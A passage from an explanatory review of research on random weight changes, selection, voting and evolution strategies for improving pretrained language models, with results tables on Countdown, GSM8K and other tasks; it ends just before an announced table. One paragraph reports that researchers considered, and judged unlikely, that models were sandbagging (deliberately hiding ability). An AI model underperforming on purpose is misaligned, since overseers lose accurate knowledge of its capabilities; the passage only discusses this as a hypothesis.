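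Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that data is the cause. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, an open model with three billion weights, damage from rounding rose early, stayed fairly level for about ten trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, and then rose sharply once the rate began to fall. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained models with 160 million weights on different amounts of data, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens, and all of them suffered similar damage after the learning rate had fallen.

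This is good evidence that the learning rate confounded the earlier comparisons, but not that the amount of data never matters. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every model in their controlled tests and still found growing sensitivity. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also saw sensitivity grow when they lowered the rate gradually. Either way, a finished model has usually been through the phase that makes it more fragile.

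Chen and colleagues report the reverse, a basin that widens as training continues. Their result comes from one small model, and they added noise of the same size to every weight, whereas Springer and colleagues scaled the noise to the spread of the weights before training. Nobody seems to have run the two tests side by side.

### A few weights matter far more than the rest

Averages over billions of weights obscure a handful of so-called super weights, which are so important that setting them to zero wrecks a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated this experiment on five models at positions that earlier work had identified. The perplexity of OLMo-7B rose from 9.59 to 42,024, close to the roughly 50,000 it would get by guessing evenly among its tokens. Its accuracy on an easy multiple-choice science test fell only from 73% to 61%, because a model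 that can no longer write can still pick the likeliest of four fixed options. Size alone doesn't identify super weights, since zeroing weights chosen by magnitude in five other models had no measurable effect.

Gaussian noise rarely causes this kind of damage because it changes a super weight about as little as it changes any other weight. An error in a stored bit can be much larger. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which eight of the bits hold a power of two. Flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.02 changes it by about 0.0001. Flipping the highest of those eight bits multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, which produces a 37-digit number that would dominate every sum it enters. Nearly all weights are small enough to be multiplied this way, so about one in sixteen random bit errors would have this effect. Integer formats limit the harm. In the 8-bit example above, the worst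 single flip changes a weight by 0.06.

Tolerance also varies between larger parts of a network. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) picked out the 1% of units in each layer whose inputs had the most unusual distribution, and set those inputs to zero whenever they were negative. Doing the same to the most ordinary units raised perplexity equally only when it covered about 20% of them in a Qwen model, 35% in a Llama model and 50% in a Mistral model. Even when perplexity rose equally, changing the unusual units mainly hurt grammar, while changing the ordinary ones did more harm to performance on science and common-sense questions. The study altered the signals passing through the network rather than its weights, so it is only indirect evidence about mutation.

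Some layers can tolerate a lot of damage. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) disturbed one layer at a time in a 40-layer model that names pictures, using noise larger than the weights themselves. The mildest settings, which affected a tenth of the layer's units, lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. With the most severe settings, the model named 10 to 25% of the pictures correctly.

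### What tolerance means for selection

If more than 90% of small mutations are neutral, meaning they leave the benchmark score unchanged, then in a batch of 30 mutated copies, 27 or more will typically tie with their parent. Selection on that score can't distinguish between the tied copies, so if one of them becomes the next parent, it does so by chance.

However, whether a mutation is neutral depends on how performance is measured. Nearly every mutation changes the loss a little, so selection on the loss could in principle rank copies with equal benchmark scores, if the loss were measured on enough text to distinguish these small differences from measurement error.

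More noise makes the differences between copies easier to detect, but Liang and colleagues' results show that most of those differences are then harmful. Selection on scores therefore works best with mutations large enough to change some answers but small enough to stay well inside the basin.

A mutated copy that scores the same as its parent still has different weights. As these neutral changes accumulate over generations, the weights can drift towards the edge of the basin while the score stays the same.

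## What fraction of random changes improve a pretrained model

About six in ten random changes to the largest model Gan and Isola tested, which has 32 billion weights, left its score on arithmetic tasks at least as high as before, compared with fewer than one in ten for the smallest, which has half a billion. Gan and Isola conclude that a large pretrained model sits in a "thicket" of better versions of itself, each good at a particular task. Their measurements have held up, but later work gives good reason to doubt that conclusion. The fractions include changes that only matched the original score, and most of the gains they report come from having 50 altered copies vote on each answer.

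### Solution density

Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that a random change raises a model's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

where s is the score on a task. They measured it on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, with a noise scale of 0.005. To map how accuracy varies around each model they scored 1,000 altered copies, and to get the distribution of scores they used 500. With m = 0, which counts a tie as a success, the density rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown as the models grew. The density at a margin of five points also rose with size.

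Using one noise scale for every model complicates the comparison, because larger models have wider basins. Noise of 0.005 seems too much for the smallest model, since almost none of its altered copies matched the original on GSM8K. Part of the rise in density with model size that Gan and Isola found therefore probably reflects how much noise a model can tolerate, and the relationship could have been different at a smaller noise scale.

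### What a neutral change scores

Suppose a test has 200 questions, the number Gan and Isola use to select copies. Suppose also that 40 of them are borderline, so that after any slight change to the weights the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, and that the other 160 results never change. Every copy is then as able as its parent. If the parent got 20 of the borderline questions right, 56% of its copies will match or beat its score. If luck moved the parent's score by just 1.5 percentage points, that share would be 87% for a parent that got 17 right and 21% for one that got 23.

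Averaged over lucky and unlucky parents, the share of neutral changes that match or beat the original is about

½ + 1 / (2√(2πk))

where k is the typical number of questions that one of the two gets right and the other gets wrong. The second term is half the probability of a tie. In the example k is 20, and the share is a little over 54%.

Gan and Isola's 64% and 60% are therefore about what we would expect if most changes to the largest model were neutral and the original model had scored slightly low by chance. Chance can't explain the 0% at the small end of the scale, where the noise must have damaged the copies. The simplest reading of the trend is that noise of this size badly damages small models and leaves the largest about as good as they were.

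Gains of five points are better evidence of real improvement. In the example, only 0.1% of copies would gain that much by luck if the parent scored 20, and 2% if it scored 17. But picking the best of many copies also selects for luck. The best of 1,000 neutral copies in the example would typically score five points above the average copy.

Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* They made 1,000 altered copies of a Qwen2.5 model, kept the one with the highest score on a selection set, and tested it on new questions. The table gives averages over five repetitions, in percent. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

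| Model and task | Selection score, original → best copy | Score on new questions, original → best copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, Countdown | 4.5 → 13.2 | 0.4 → 6.8 |
| 0.5 billion, GSM8K | 57.1 → 61.4 | 43.8 → 44.0 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 72.0 → 79.3 | 61.5 → 66.1 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 58.0 → 63.3 | 41.0 → 39.8 |
| 3 billion, Countdown | 12.5 → 26.2 | 15.5 → 18.9 |

A good part of the gain is real in some rows, but it disappears entirely in others. Cendra and colleagues also took 200 candidates from one GSM8K run and tested all of them on new questions. Test accuracy rose with selection score until the selection score reached about 80%, then stayed at about 68% as selection scores climbed to 88%. Using 1,000 questions instead of 200 to choose among candidates raised the best result on new questions from 71.0% to 73.5%.

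### Specialists

Gan and Isola also asked whether a copy that is good at one task is good at the others. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks, which covered mathematics, programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and chemistry. From the rankings they computed a number they call spectral discordance:

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two different tasks)

D is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and 1 if their rankings are unrelated. With seven tasks, it can reach 1.17 when copies that do well on one task tend to do badly on the rest. D rose with model size. The copies also formed clusters with similar strengths and weaknesses, such as doing well at mathematics and badly at chemistry. Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists and that no nearby model is better all round.

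Luck also produces a D of about 1. If all the copies are equally good, their ranking on each task depends on which borderline questions they happen to get right, and luck in chemistry is unrelated to luck in arithmetic. In a small model, strong noise damages every ability at once, so the most damaged copies rank last on every task and D is low. D would then rise with model size even if there were no specialists. Ranking the same copies again on new questions would distinguish specialization from luck, since a real specialist would keep its rank.

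Gan and Isola illustrate their idea of where specialists come from with a toy model, a small network that predicts the next value of a curve from the last few and so can extend the curve step by step. They altered its weights at random 1,000 times and tested how well the copies continued a straight line. Without pretraining, the changes hardly affected the network's output and no copy came close, which they compare to looking for a needle in a haystack. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, the copies continued the line in many different ways, and a few followed it closely. They call this case the thicket. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network's predictions were already nearly perfect and no change could help, which they call a plateau.

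In the thicket case, the network was trained on several kinds of curve and can't always identify which kind it has been given from a short stretch. A random change to its weights can shift its predictions towards lines. The network could already draw lines, and the change made it more likely to do so.

In *When does RandOpt work?*, Liu built an even simpler version that uses only sine waves. The network had to fit one wave for longer stretches than it had trained on. An ordinary gradient method did better than picking good random changes for short stretches, but random changes did better for stretches at least five times the training length, with an error of 0.081 against 0.234 at five times. Liu guesses that a long chain of predictions makes the loss so rugged that gradients become misleading. The results changed noticeably with the random seed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

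### RandOpt and the vote

Gan and Isola built a method called RandOpt on these observations. It makes copies of a model, usually 5,000, and adds random noise to their weights at scales of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. It scores each copy on 200 training examples and keeps the best ones, usually 50. All the kept copies then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. The procedure uses no gradients, and the copies can all run at the same time. On a cluster of 200 processors, Gan and Isola ran the search on a seven-billion-weight model with 2,000 copies in 3.2 minutes.

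RandOpt raised Llama-3.1-8B from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown. On GSM8K, it raised the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 58.8% to 76.4%. GRPO, a common gradient-based reinforcement learning method, reached 72.1% with the same training compute. But the model trained with GRPO gave one answer per question, while RandOpt's score came from a vote over 50 answers. An evolution strategy's final model reached 80.4% when its score also came from a vote over 50 answers.

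When randomly changed copies of a model vote on an answer, the vote can be right much more often than the individual copies. If 40% of the copies find the right answer to a question and the other 60% scatter over many different wrong ones, the right answer wins. But an evolving population needs individual copies that are better than their parent, and fifty copies that vote have no single set of weights to pass on.

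Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, list the results of both kinds side by side. These are some of them, in percent:

| Model and task | Original | Best single copy | Vote of the best 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, Countdown | 6.7 | 9.1 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 58.8 | 59.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, GSM8K | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.1 |
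| OLMo-3, 7 billion, Countdown | 64.8 | 74.4 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion, Countdown | 10.8 | 10.7 | 63.6 |

Across all 25 combinations of model and task in their comparison, the best single copy gained 1.6 points on average and the vote gained 14.4. Estimates for single copies vary between studies. For the second row, Cendra and colleagues quote 67.9% from Gan and Isola, well above the 59.1% here, but single copies still score far below the vote.

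Having several copies can matter more than choosing the best ones. Yoshihara and Hamade (2026), in *Modular Norm RandOpt*, scaled the noise separately for each part of the network so that every part changed by a suitable amount. On GSM8K, they made only 25 copies and had them all vote, without any selection, and this beat RandOpt's vote of the best 25 out of 300. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight model, the original scored 12.4%, the best of 3,000 copies scored 16.2% on its own, and a vote of 25 from a similar number scored 39.1%.

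*Iterative RandOpt*, a follow-up from MIT, turns the committee back into one model by using gradients to train the model on the selected copies' worked answers. It then alters the trained model at random and repeats the process. Four rounds brought a seven-billion-weight OLMo-3 model to 92.9% on GSM8K. Because the training step uses gradients, the method doesn't rely on mutation and selection alone.

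### What the improved answers consist of

Gan and Isola compared the three-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model's original answers on GSM8K with those from a vote of 50. The vote scored 86.7%. Format repairs contributed 19.0 points of that score, on problems the original model had solved but whose answers it had put where a strict checker didn't read them. Another 12.3 points came from problems the original had got wrong. The vote also got 0.7% of problems wrong that the original had got right.

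These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker. The same model scored 79.8% in Gan and Isola's main results, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how the checker treats format. Part of the 12.3-point gain also comes from voting, which raised the unaltered model's score from 79.8% to 82.5% when applied to its repeated answers.

The chemistry task shows how a model's score can rise without any skill at chemistry. The task is to sort reactions into ten classes, and always naming the most common class scores 31.9%. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, ran Gan and Isola's code and found that RandOpt's vote scored exactly 31.9% with every Qwen2.5 model they tried. Selection had favoured copies that keep giving the same answer, which raises the score on this test. Gan and Isola would count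 such a copy as a chemistry expert, because they define an expert as a copy that does well on the benchmark.

Gan and Isola also considered the explanation that the models had learned to hide some of their ability, known as sandbagging, and that noise disrupted the hiding. They think this is unlikely because RandOpt also improved a version of OLMo-3 whose training data and methods are public and include nothing that teaches sandbagging.

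### The same gains with frozen weights

In October 2026, Dufour and colleagues tested whether the altered weights were necessary. They first repeated Gan and Isola's experiments with OLMo-3-7B. On Countdown, their accuracy was 6.8 points higher than in the original experiments, and on the other six tasks the results differed by at most 3.7 points. They then altered less and less of the network.

A language model consists of a stack of similar blocks that the data passes through in turn. Altering every weight and voting raised Countdown accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Altering any single block recovered much of that gain, and altering just one component of the first block, such as one of its tables of weights, recovered at least 85% of it.

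Dufour and colleagues next left the weights unchanged and added noise to the logits, the raw scores a language model computes for each token in its vocabulary as its last step. In this experiment, the token with the highest logit always comes next. Each "copy" had its own fixed list of random numbers, one for each token, which was added to the logits at every step of every answer. For OLMo-3-7B, they used a noise scale of 2, so a token whose random number is 1 becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to a token whose number is 0. This makes some tokens consistently more likely in each copy without changing what the network computes from a given text. Selection and voting worked as in RandOpt.

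The table gives the results for OLMo-3-7B, in percent. The averaged-weights column is for a single model whose weights are the average of the 50 selected copies. The last column is for a vote over 50 answers from the unaltered model, which differ only because of random token sampling. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

| Task | Original | Averaged weights | Vote, altered weights | Vote, altered logits | Vote, nothing altered |
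|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 62.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| MBPP | 64.3 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

In a comparison with equal budgets across four models and seven tasks, altering weights and altering logits gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 cases. Altering logits did better in three of the remaining cases and worse in the other three. For the strong model in the table, a vote among the unaltered model's answers, without selection (last column), does about as well on Countdown and GSM8K. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for that kind of vote on Countdown, so the two teams' results differ sharply on the most informative baseline.

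Averaging the selected copies' weights is the most direct test of whether they share an improvement. Fifty random changes point in almost unrelated directions, so averaging them shrinks the random part to about a seventh of its length and keeps whatever they have in common. The averaged model was 1.8 points better than the original on Countdown, close to what a selected copy gained by itself. The best copy was 11 points better on the selection questions but only 2.4 points better on new ones. Averaging didn't remove much improvement because the selected copies had little to begin with.

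Selection had added almost nothing to these copies' scores. On 200 new Countdown questions, the selected copies averaged 69.7%, unselected random copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%, so random changes alone accounted for nearly all of the small gain. This would be expected if the original were at a low point in performance, where almost any change is an improvement. When Dufour and colleagues altered one of several large tables of weights in the first block, 92 to 98% of the copies beat the original on the selection questions.

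### What remains of the thicket

Dufour and colleagues don't dispute that RandOpt works, and write that their findings "do not rule out useful local structure in weight space". The largest language model they tested had seven billion weights, while Gan and Isola's highest densities come from a 32-billion-weight model. Dufour and colleagues also found that selection matters when the model is weak. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, voting over ordinary answers reached 24.9%, while voting over answers from selected copies reached 33.2% with altered weights and 40.4% with altered logits.

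Their theoretical argument covers only small changes to the weights. It assumes that noise in the weights shifts the logits in proportion to the noise scale. At a scale of 0.001, this approximation correctly predicts 90% of the cases in which noise changes the model's preferred next token. That share falls to 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, where the effect of noise on the logits must be more complicated than a proportional shift.

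The best evidence that scores carry information about the weights comes from Zhang and colleagues. For each of their 25 combinations of model and task, they randomly split the 50 highest-scoring copies into two halves and compared them. The halves agreed on an average direction in only 10 cases, but in all 25, the directions in which the copies varied most overlapped more than expected by chance. Plain averaging misses most of this shared structure. A more careful weighted combination, which they checked on separate questions before accepting, produced single models that beat the original by 8.1 points on average. On Countdown, it raised Llama-3.1-8B from 10.8% to 42.3%, although the best single copy had gained nothing. Random changes and their scores can therefore be used to find much better weights, but a single random change is very unlikely to produce them.

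Cendra and colleagues found a similar case using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. One of ten runs with the three-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model produced a copy that scored 34.5% on new Countdown questions, compared with 15.5% for the original and 18.9% for the best of 1,000 randomly changed copies. Later runs, including some in the same small slice of weight space, did not reach that region again.

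Good copies can therefore exist without being easy to find. *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* (Lžičař, ICML 2026) tested this by confining the search to a space of eight directions and to smaller subspaces within it. The model was the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and the task was Countdown. Every method had the same number of queries and had to choose its copy before seeing the test. The small fixed subspaces did better than ordinary selection among full random changes in two of four test windows and worse in the other two. Results looked stronger when the winner was chosen by its test score, which isn't possible in practice. Lžičař reads the outcome as evidence against a single core of good directions that scores can reveal. Four windows on one task can't support a much broader conclusion.

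In the conference version of their paper, Gan and Isola say that good solutions are scarce in "smaller or insufficiently trained models", whereas the earlier version mentioned only small ones. They also leave open how far random changes can extend a model's existing abilities, since their gains levelled off as they used more copies and larger models.

### Random edits to a model that gets stuck

All of these experiments altered the weights with Gaussian noise. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights, could improve by reading and editing its own weights. Its baseline, which involved no reading, was a cruder kind of random change. Each random edit selected a stretch of up to 131,072 entries in one of the model's tables of weights, then set them to zero, multiplied them by a number between −3 and 3, or replaced them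 with random values.

Ling and colleagues applied 352 such edits to the original model, one at a time, and scored each result on 128 GSM8K training questions. The model samples its tokens randomly, so its score varies by a few points even without edits. To measure this variation, they reran the unedited model about 45 times and took the middle 90% of the score changes as a noise band. The score change was above the band for 24 edits, below it for 78 and inside it for 250.

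If every edit were neutral, about 5% of them, or 18, would land above the band by chance, and about as many below it. In fact, 24 landed above, barely more than expected, and 78 landed below, over four times the expected number. As a group, the edits did far more harm than good, but a few did help. Ling and colleagues rescored the eight best on 512 further questions and gave the winner the full GSM8K test. That edit, which multiplied 4,096 weights by −2, raised accuracy from about 12% to 22.3%. On MATH-500, the best edit raised the score from 7% to 14%.

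The reason is that an edit can stop the model from repeating itself, which has little to do with mathematics. Qwen3.5-0.8B often gets stuck in a loop while it works through a problem, and the original failed to finish on about 90% of the questions. Almost every answer that an edit corrected was one the original had never completed. Any change that breaks the loop raises the score, so this model had an unusually easy fault for a random change to repair.

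Ling and colleagues then let random edits accumulate over three rounds. Each round tried a fixed number of edits on two fresh batches of 32 practice questions. They kept an edit if the model did no worse on either batch and got at least one more answer right in total. On GSM8K, the best model from random search scored 32.8%, about the same as the 31.9% reached when the model chose its own edits under the same rules. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement with the same number of edits, while the model's own edits reached 17.3%. Random search reached 13.6% with about 70% more edits.

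A rule like this lets through many edits that don't help. A neutral edit has a little over a 50% chance of doing no worse on one batch, and about a 30% chance of doing no worse on both batches and gaining at least one answer. Ling and colleagues used separate validation questions to check the runs in which the model chose its own edits. Validation accuracy fell in more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit. Using batches of 128 questions and requiring a gain of three answers helped, but on the mathematics problems, a third of the rounds that kept an edit still made the model worse.

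## Selection over many generations in a pretrained model

Ling and colleagues accumulated random edits for only three rounds. Other researchers have altered, scored and updated a model for hundreds of rounds, which can improve a single set of weights far more than picking the best of many copies once. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) raised a three-billion-weight model's score on Countdown from 10.0% to 60.5% with 30 altered copies per round. Their method averages the random changes instead of choosing among them, so it only partly tests natural selection. Nobody seems to have published a comparable run of a plain genetic algorithm on a model with billions of weights.

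### Two ways to use the same scores

A genetic algorithm makes N mutated copies of a model, scores them and keeps the best few. It then fills the next generation with mutated copies of the survivors, and repeats. Many versions also recombine the survivors, but the algorithm can run with mutation and selection alone.

Suppose a model has just two weights, a and b, and its score is 10 − (a − 2)² − (b − 1)². The best possible score is 10, at a = 2 and b = 1. The parent has both weights at zero and scores 5. With a noise scale of 0.5, four mutated copies might look like this:

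| Copy | Random numbers ε | Weights (a, b) | Score | Normalized score z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, −0.4 | 0.4, −0.2 | 6.00 | 0.92 |
| 2 | −1.0, 0.6 | −0.5, 0.3 | 3.26 | −0.88 |
| 3 | 0.2, 1.2 | 0.1, 0.6 | 6.23 | 1.07 |
| 4 | −0.4, −1.0 | −0.2, −0.5 | 2.91 | −1.11 |

A genetic algorithm with two survivors per generation would keep copies 1 and 3 and make two mutated copies of each. If the new copies have the weights (0.7, 0.2), (0.2, −0.8), (0.6, 0.5) and (−0.2, 0.8), they score 7.67, 3.52, 7.79 and 5.12. The copies scoring 7.67 and 7.79 become the next parents.

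An evolution strategy makes and scores the same four copies, then throws them all away. It moves the parent to

θ_new = θ + α (1/N) Σₙ zₙεₙ

where α sets the size of the step and zₙ is a copy's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With α = 1, weight a moves by (0.92 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 1.0 + 1.07 × 0.2 + 1.11 × 0.4)/4 = 0.57, and the same sum for b gives 0.37. The new parent scores 7.56, more than any of the four copies. The bad copies were as useful as the good ones, because a negative z reverses their mutations. The step points 7 degrees away from the steepest way up, while the mutation of the best copy was 54 degrees off.

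Two weights flatter the genetic algorithm, since a random move points roughly uphill far more often in two dimensions than in billions.

### Whether averaging still counts as selection

An evolution strategy estimates a gradient using only random changes and their scores, without working backwards through the network. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard result that the strategy's step, before the scores are normalized, is on average the gradient of a smoothed score, meaning the average score of all the mutated copies a parent could have.

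It is closer to ordinary selection than this makes it sound. Suppose the mutated copies reproduced by themselves, and each left offspring in proportion to 1 + cz, for some small c. The average weights of the next generation would be

θ + σ (1/N) Σₙ εₙ + cσ (1/N) Σₙ zₙεₙ

The last term is the evolution strategy's step, and the middle term is leftover noise. Selection moves a population's average weights in the direction the evolution strategy would take, but no individual has those average weights. Each one carries its own full-sized mutation, nearly all of which is noise. An evolution strategy needs someone to collect every score and compute the average, and a population of copies left to multiply would not do this.

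So if the evolution strategy succeeds, then random changes and their scores contain enough information to improve a model. Its success is weaker evidence that a model can improve when selection only keeps or discards each copy.

### Accepting or rejecting one mutation at a time

Even without averaging within a generation, selection follows the gradient in a statistical sense. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a single network that mutates repeatedly. At each step, Gaussian noise changes every weight, and the network keeps the change with probability

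min(1, e^(−βΔL))

where ΔL is the resulting change in the loss. The number β sets how strict the rule is. With infinite β, the network keeps only changes that don't raise the loss.

Under the strict rule, the average movement per try is

−(σ/√(2π)) ∇L/|∇L|

Along the gradient, the mutation is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Selection keeps the downhill half of these mutations and leaves the weights unchanged for the uphill half, so the average movement is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, downhill. In every direction at right angles to the gradient, positive and negative moves survive equally often and average zero. With a finite β, the average movement is −(βσ²/2)∇L, which is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

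The proof assumes that mutations are small enough for the loss to change almost linearly across each one. It also assumes that the loss depends only on the weights, which rules out a score that changes with each fresh batch of questions. Gradient descent matches the average of many independent runs, and individual runs fluctuate around that average. Whitelam and colleagues tested this on two networks, with 90 and 7,489 weights, that learned to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 runs of the smaller network, and of 100 runs of the larger one, closely tracked gradient descent weight by weight. Larger mutations spoiled the match. Some networks could still learn by a different route, but with sufficiently large mutations learning would take impractically long.

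Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic prove in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* that, on a smooth loss with a non-zero slope, the single best of many mutations approaches the gradient step as the number of mutations goes to infinity and their size goes to zero. The result covers the mutation-only genetic algorithm but not evolution strategies, because those combine several evaluations.

### How many tries it takes

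Evolution and gradient descent differ most in the number of evaluations they use, which neither theorem limits. In a model with seven billion weights, an accepted mutation moves the weights about 0.8σ down the gradient and 84,000σ perpendicular to it.

The earlier parabola approximation gives a rough price. Write k for σ tr(H)/(2|g|), the ratio that determines the odds of improvement. Under the strict rule, the average gain per try is

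σ|g| [φ(k) − kΦ(−k)]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The best noise scale puts k near 0.6. About 27% of mutations then succeed, and the average gain is 0.2|g|²/tr(H) per try. Since a well-sized gradient step gains at least |g|²/(2λ_max), matching it takes at least 2.5 tries for every unit of effective rank. With an effective rank of 1,000, that is 2,500 evaluations, compared with the three or so that a gradient step costs.

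Repeated selection still achieves far more than a single round. At this effective rank, picking the best of 5,000 mutations made all at once achieves at most 1.7% of a gradient step, while testing 5,000 mutations one after another and building on each success could achieve as much as two steps. With only 30 evaluations, in units of |g|²/tr(H), the best of 30 mutations gains about 2.1, thirty successive tries gain 6, and an evolution strategy, which averages across mutations, gains 15. Averaging is therefore only 2.5 times as efficient as successive trial and error, provided that every score is exact. With noisy scores the gap should widen, because accept-or-reject selection relies on a separate score for each small change, while errors partly cancel in an average.

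Kucharavy and colleagues argue that averaging mutations is unnecessary and perhaps harmful. They trained a small image network with 9,854 weights to recognize handwritten digits, trying 20 mutations at each step and combining none of them. It passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps, so the method works, but poorly, since gradient-trained networks routinely exceed 98% on this task. Their main evidence is that successful mutations are at right angles to one another, as unrelated random directions would be. But we would also expect this if each mutation had a tiny useful part and a huge irrelevant one, in which case averaging would bring out the useful part. Averaging also did better in Dailey and colleagues' direct comparison in a seven-billion-weight model.

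### Why thirty copies looked far too few

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used an evolution strategy to train networks for games and simulated control tasks, with results comparable to reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues report that this and similar work used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. Also in 2017, Such and colleagues got good results with a mutation-only genetic algorithm on networks of up to about four million weights. A 2019 analysis suggested that the difficulty of searching over weights grows with the square of their number, and extrapolating from this made the approach look hopeless for models with billions of weights.

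Geometry seems to support that pessimism. With only 100 weights, a random direction has about a one in 10³¹ chance of falling within 30 degrees of the gradient, according to a formula from Kucharavy and colleagues. Averaging doesn't solve this problem either. With 30 copies of a seven-billion-weight model and perfect scores, the evolution strategy's step is still about 89.996 degrees from the gradient.

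But when the effective rank is low, most movement perpendicular to the gradient does little harm, so a small component along the gradient is enough to improve the model. Ba and colleagues found that larger pretrained models need smaller populations.

Qiu and colleagues used a noise scale of 0.001 and a step size α of 0.0005 for 500 rounds, with 200 training problems. If every copy attempts every problem in each round, the copies produce three million answers in total. They always choose the most likely next token, so their scores differ only because their weights differ. Each machine needs to send only random seeds and scores, and none needs the extra memory that gradients require.

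The model ends up moderately far from where it started. Each round averages 30 mutations into an update of about 0.00009 per weight, and 500 such updates in unrelated directions add up to about 0.002. For a seven-billion-weight model, this is close to the limit below which Chen and colleagues found that random noise does little damage. Qiu and colleagues report that, on Countdown, the sizes of the weight changes are nearly indistinguishable from those of a random walk. The improvement comes from a tiny, consistent part of the movement.

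### The Countdown results

The comparison is with reinforcement learning methods that use gradients. GRPO samples several answers to each question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and uses gradients to make the tokens in the better answers more likely. PPO is an older method that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, and Dr.GRPO is a variant of GRPO with different normalization. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 test problems that each method solved. For the GRPO-Zero code, it shows the better result from two group sizes.

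| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO (GRPO-Zero code) | GRPO (VERL code) | Dr.GRPO (VERL code) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
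| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy scores highest in every row, but its margin depends heavily on how strong the competing methods are. The latest version of the paper adds the two VERL columns, which reduce the evolution strategy's lead from 13.9 points to 0.9 on the smallest model and from 22.5 to 6.3 on the 1.5-billion-weight model.

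Every method had the same number of evaluations. Qiu and colleagues used one setting of the evolution strategy for all seven models. For PPO and the GRPO-Zero code, they tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty on each model and kept the best. The KL penalty increases as the probabilities a model assigns to text move away from those of the original model. The stronger VERL baselines ran with standard default settings and were not tuned for each model.

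The low starting scores should also be interpreted with caution. The unaltered 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model scored 0.7% here, 6.7% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 12.4% in Yoshihara and Hamade's. Differences in prompts and checkers probably explain much of this variation, and some of the rise to 37.3% likely came from the model learning to give its answer in the expected format.

Still, the gains are much larger than those from one round of selection. Llama-3.1-8B reached 61.2% with one set of weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues' best single altered copy of it had gained nothing. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) switched off the update and searched only among altered copies of the original model. On three mathematical optimization problems, the altered copies could help find better solutions, but sampling repeatedly from the unaltered model worked better.

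Qiu and colleagues also improved a 14-billion-weight model from 0.2% to 29.5% on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles and a three-billion-weight model from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku. On standard mathematics benchmarks, the evolution strategy was only competitive with published reinforcement learning models. Even that result slightly overstates its performance, because the researchers had no separate validation set and chose which saved versions to report partly by their benchmark scores.

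### What independent tests found

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of Qiu and colleagues' code with runs of the VERL version of GRPO. The table shows the highest validation accuracy each run reached, in percent. OlympiadBench is a set of competition problems.

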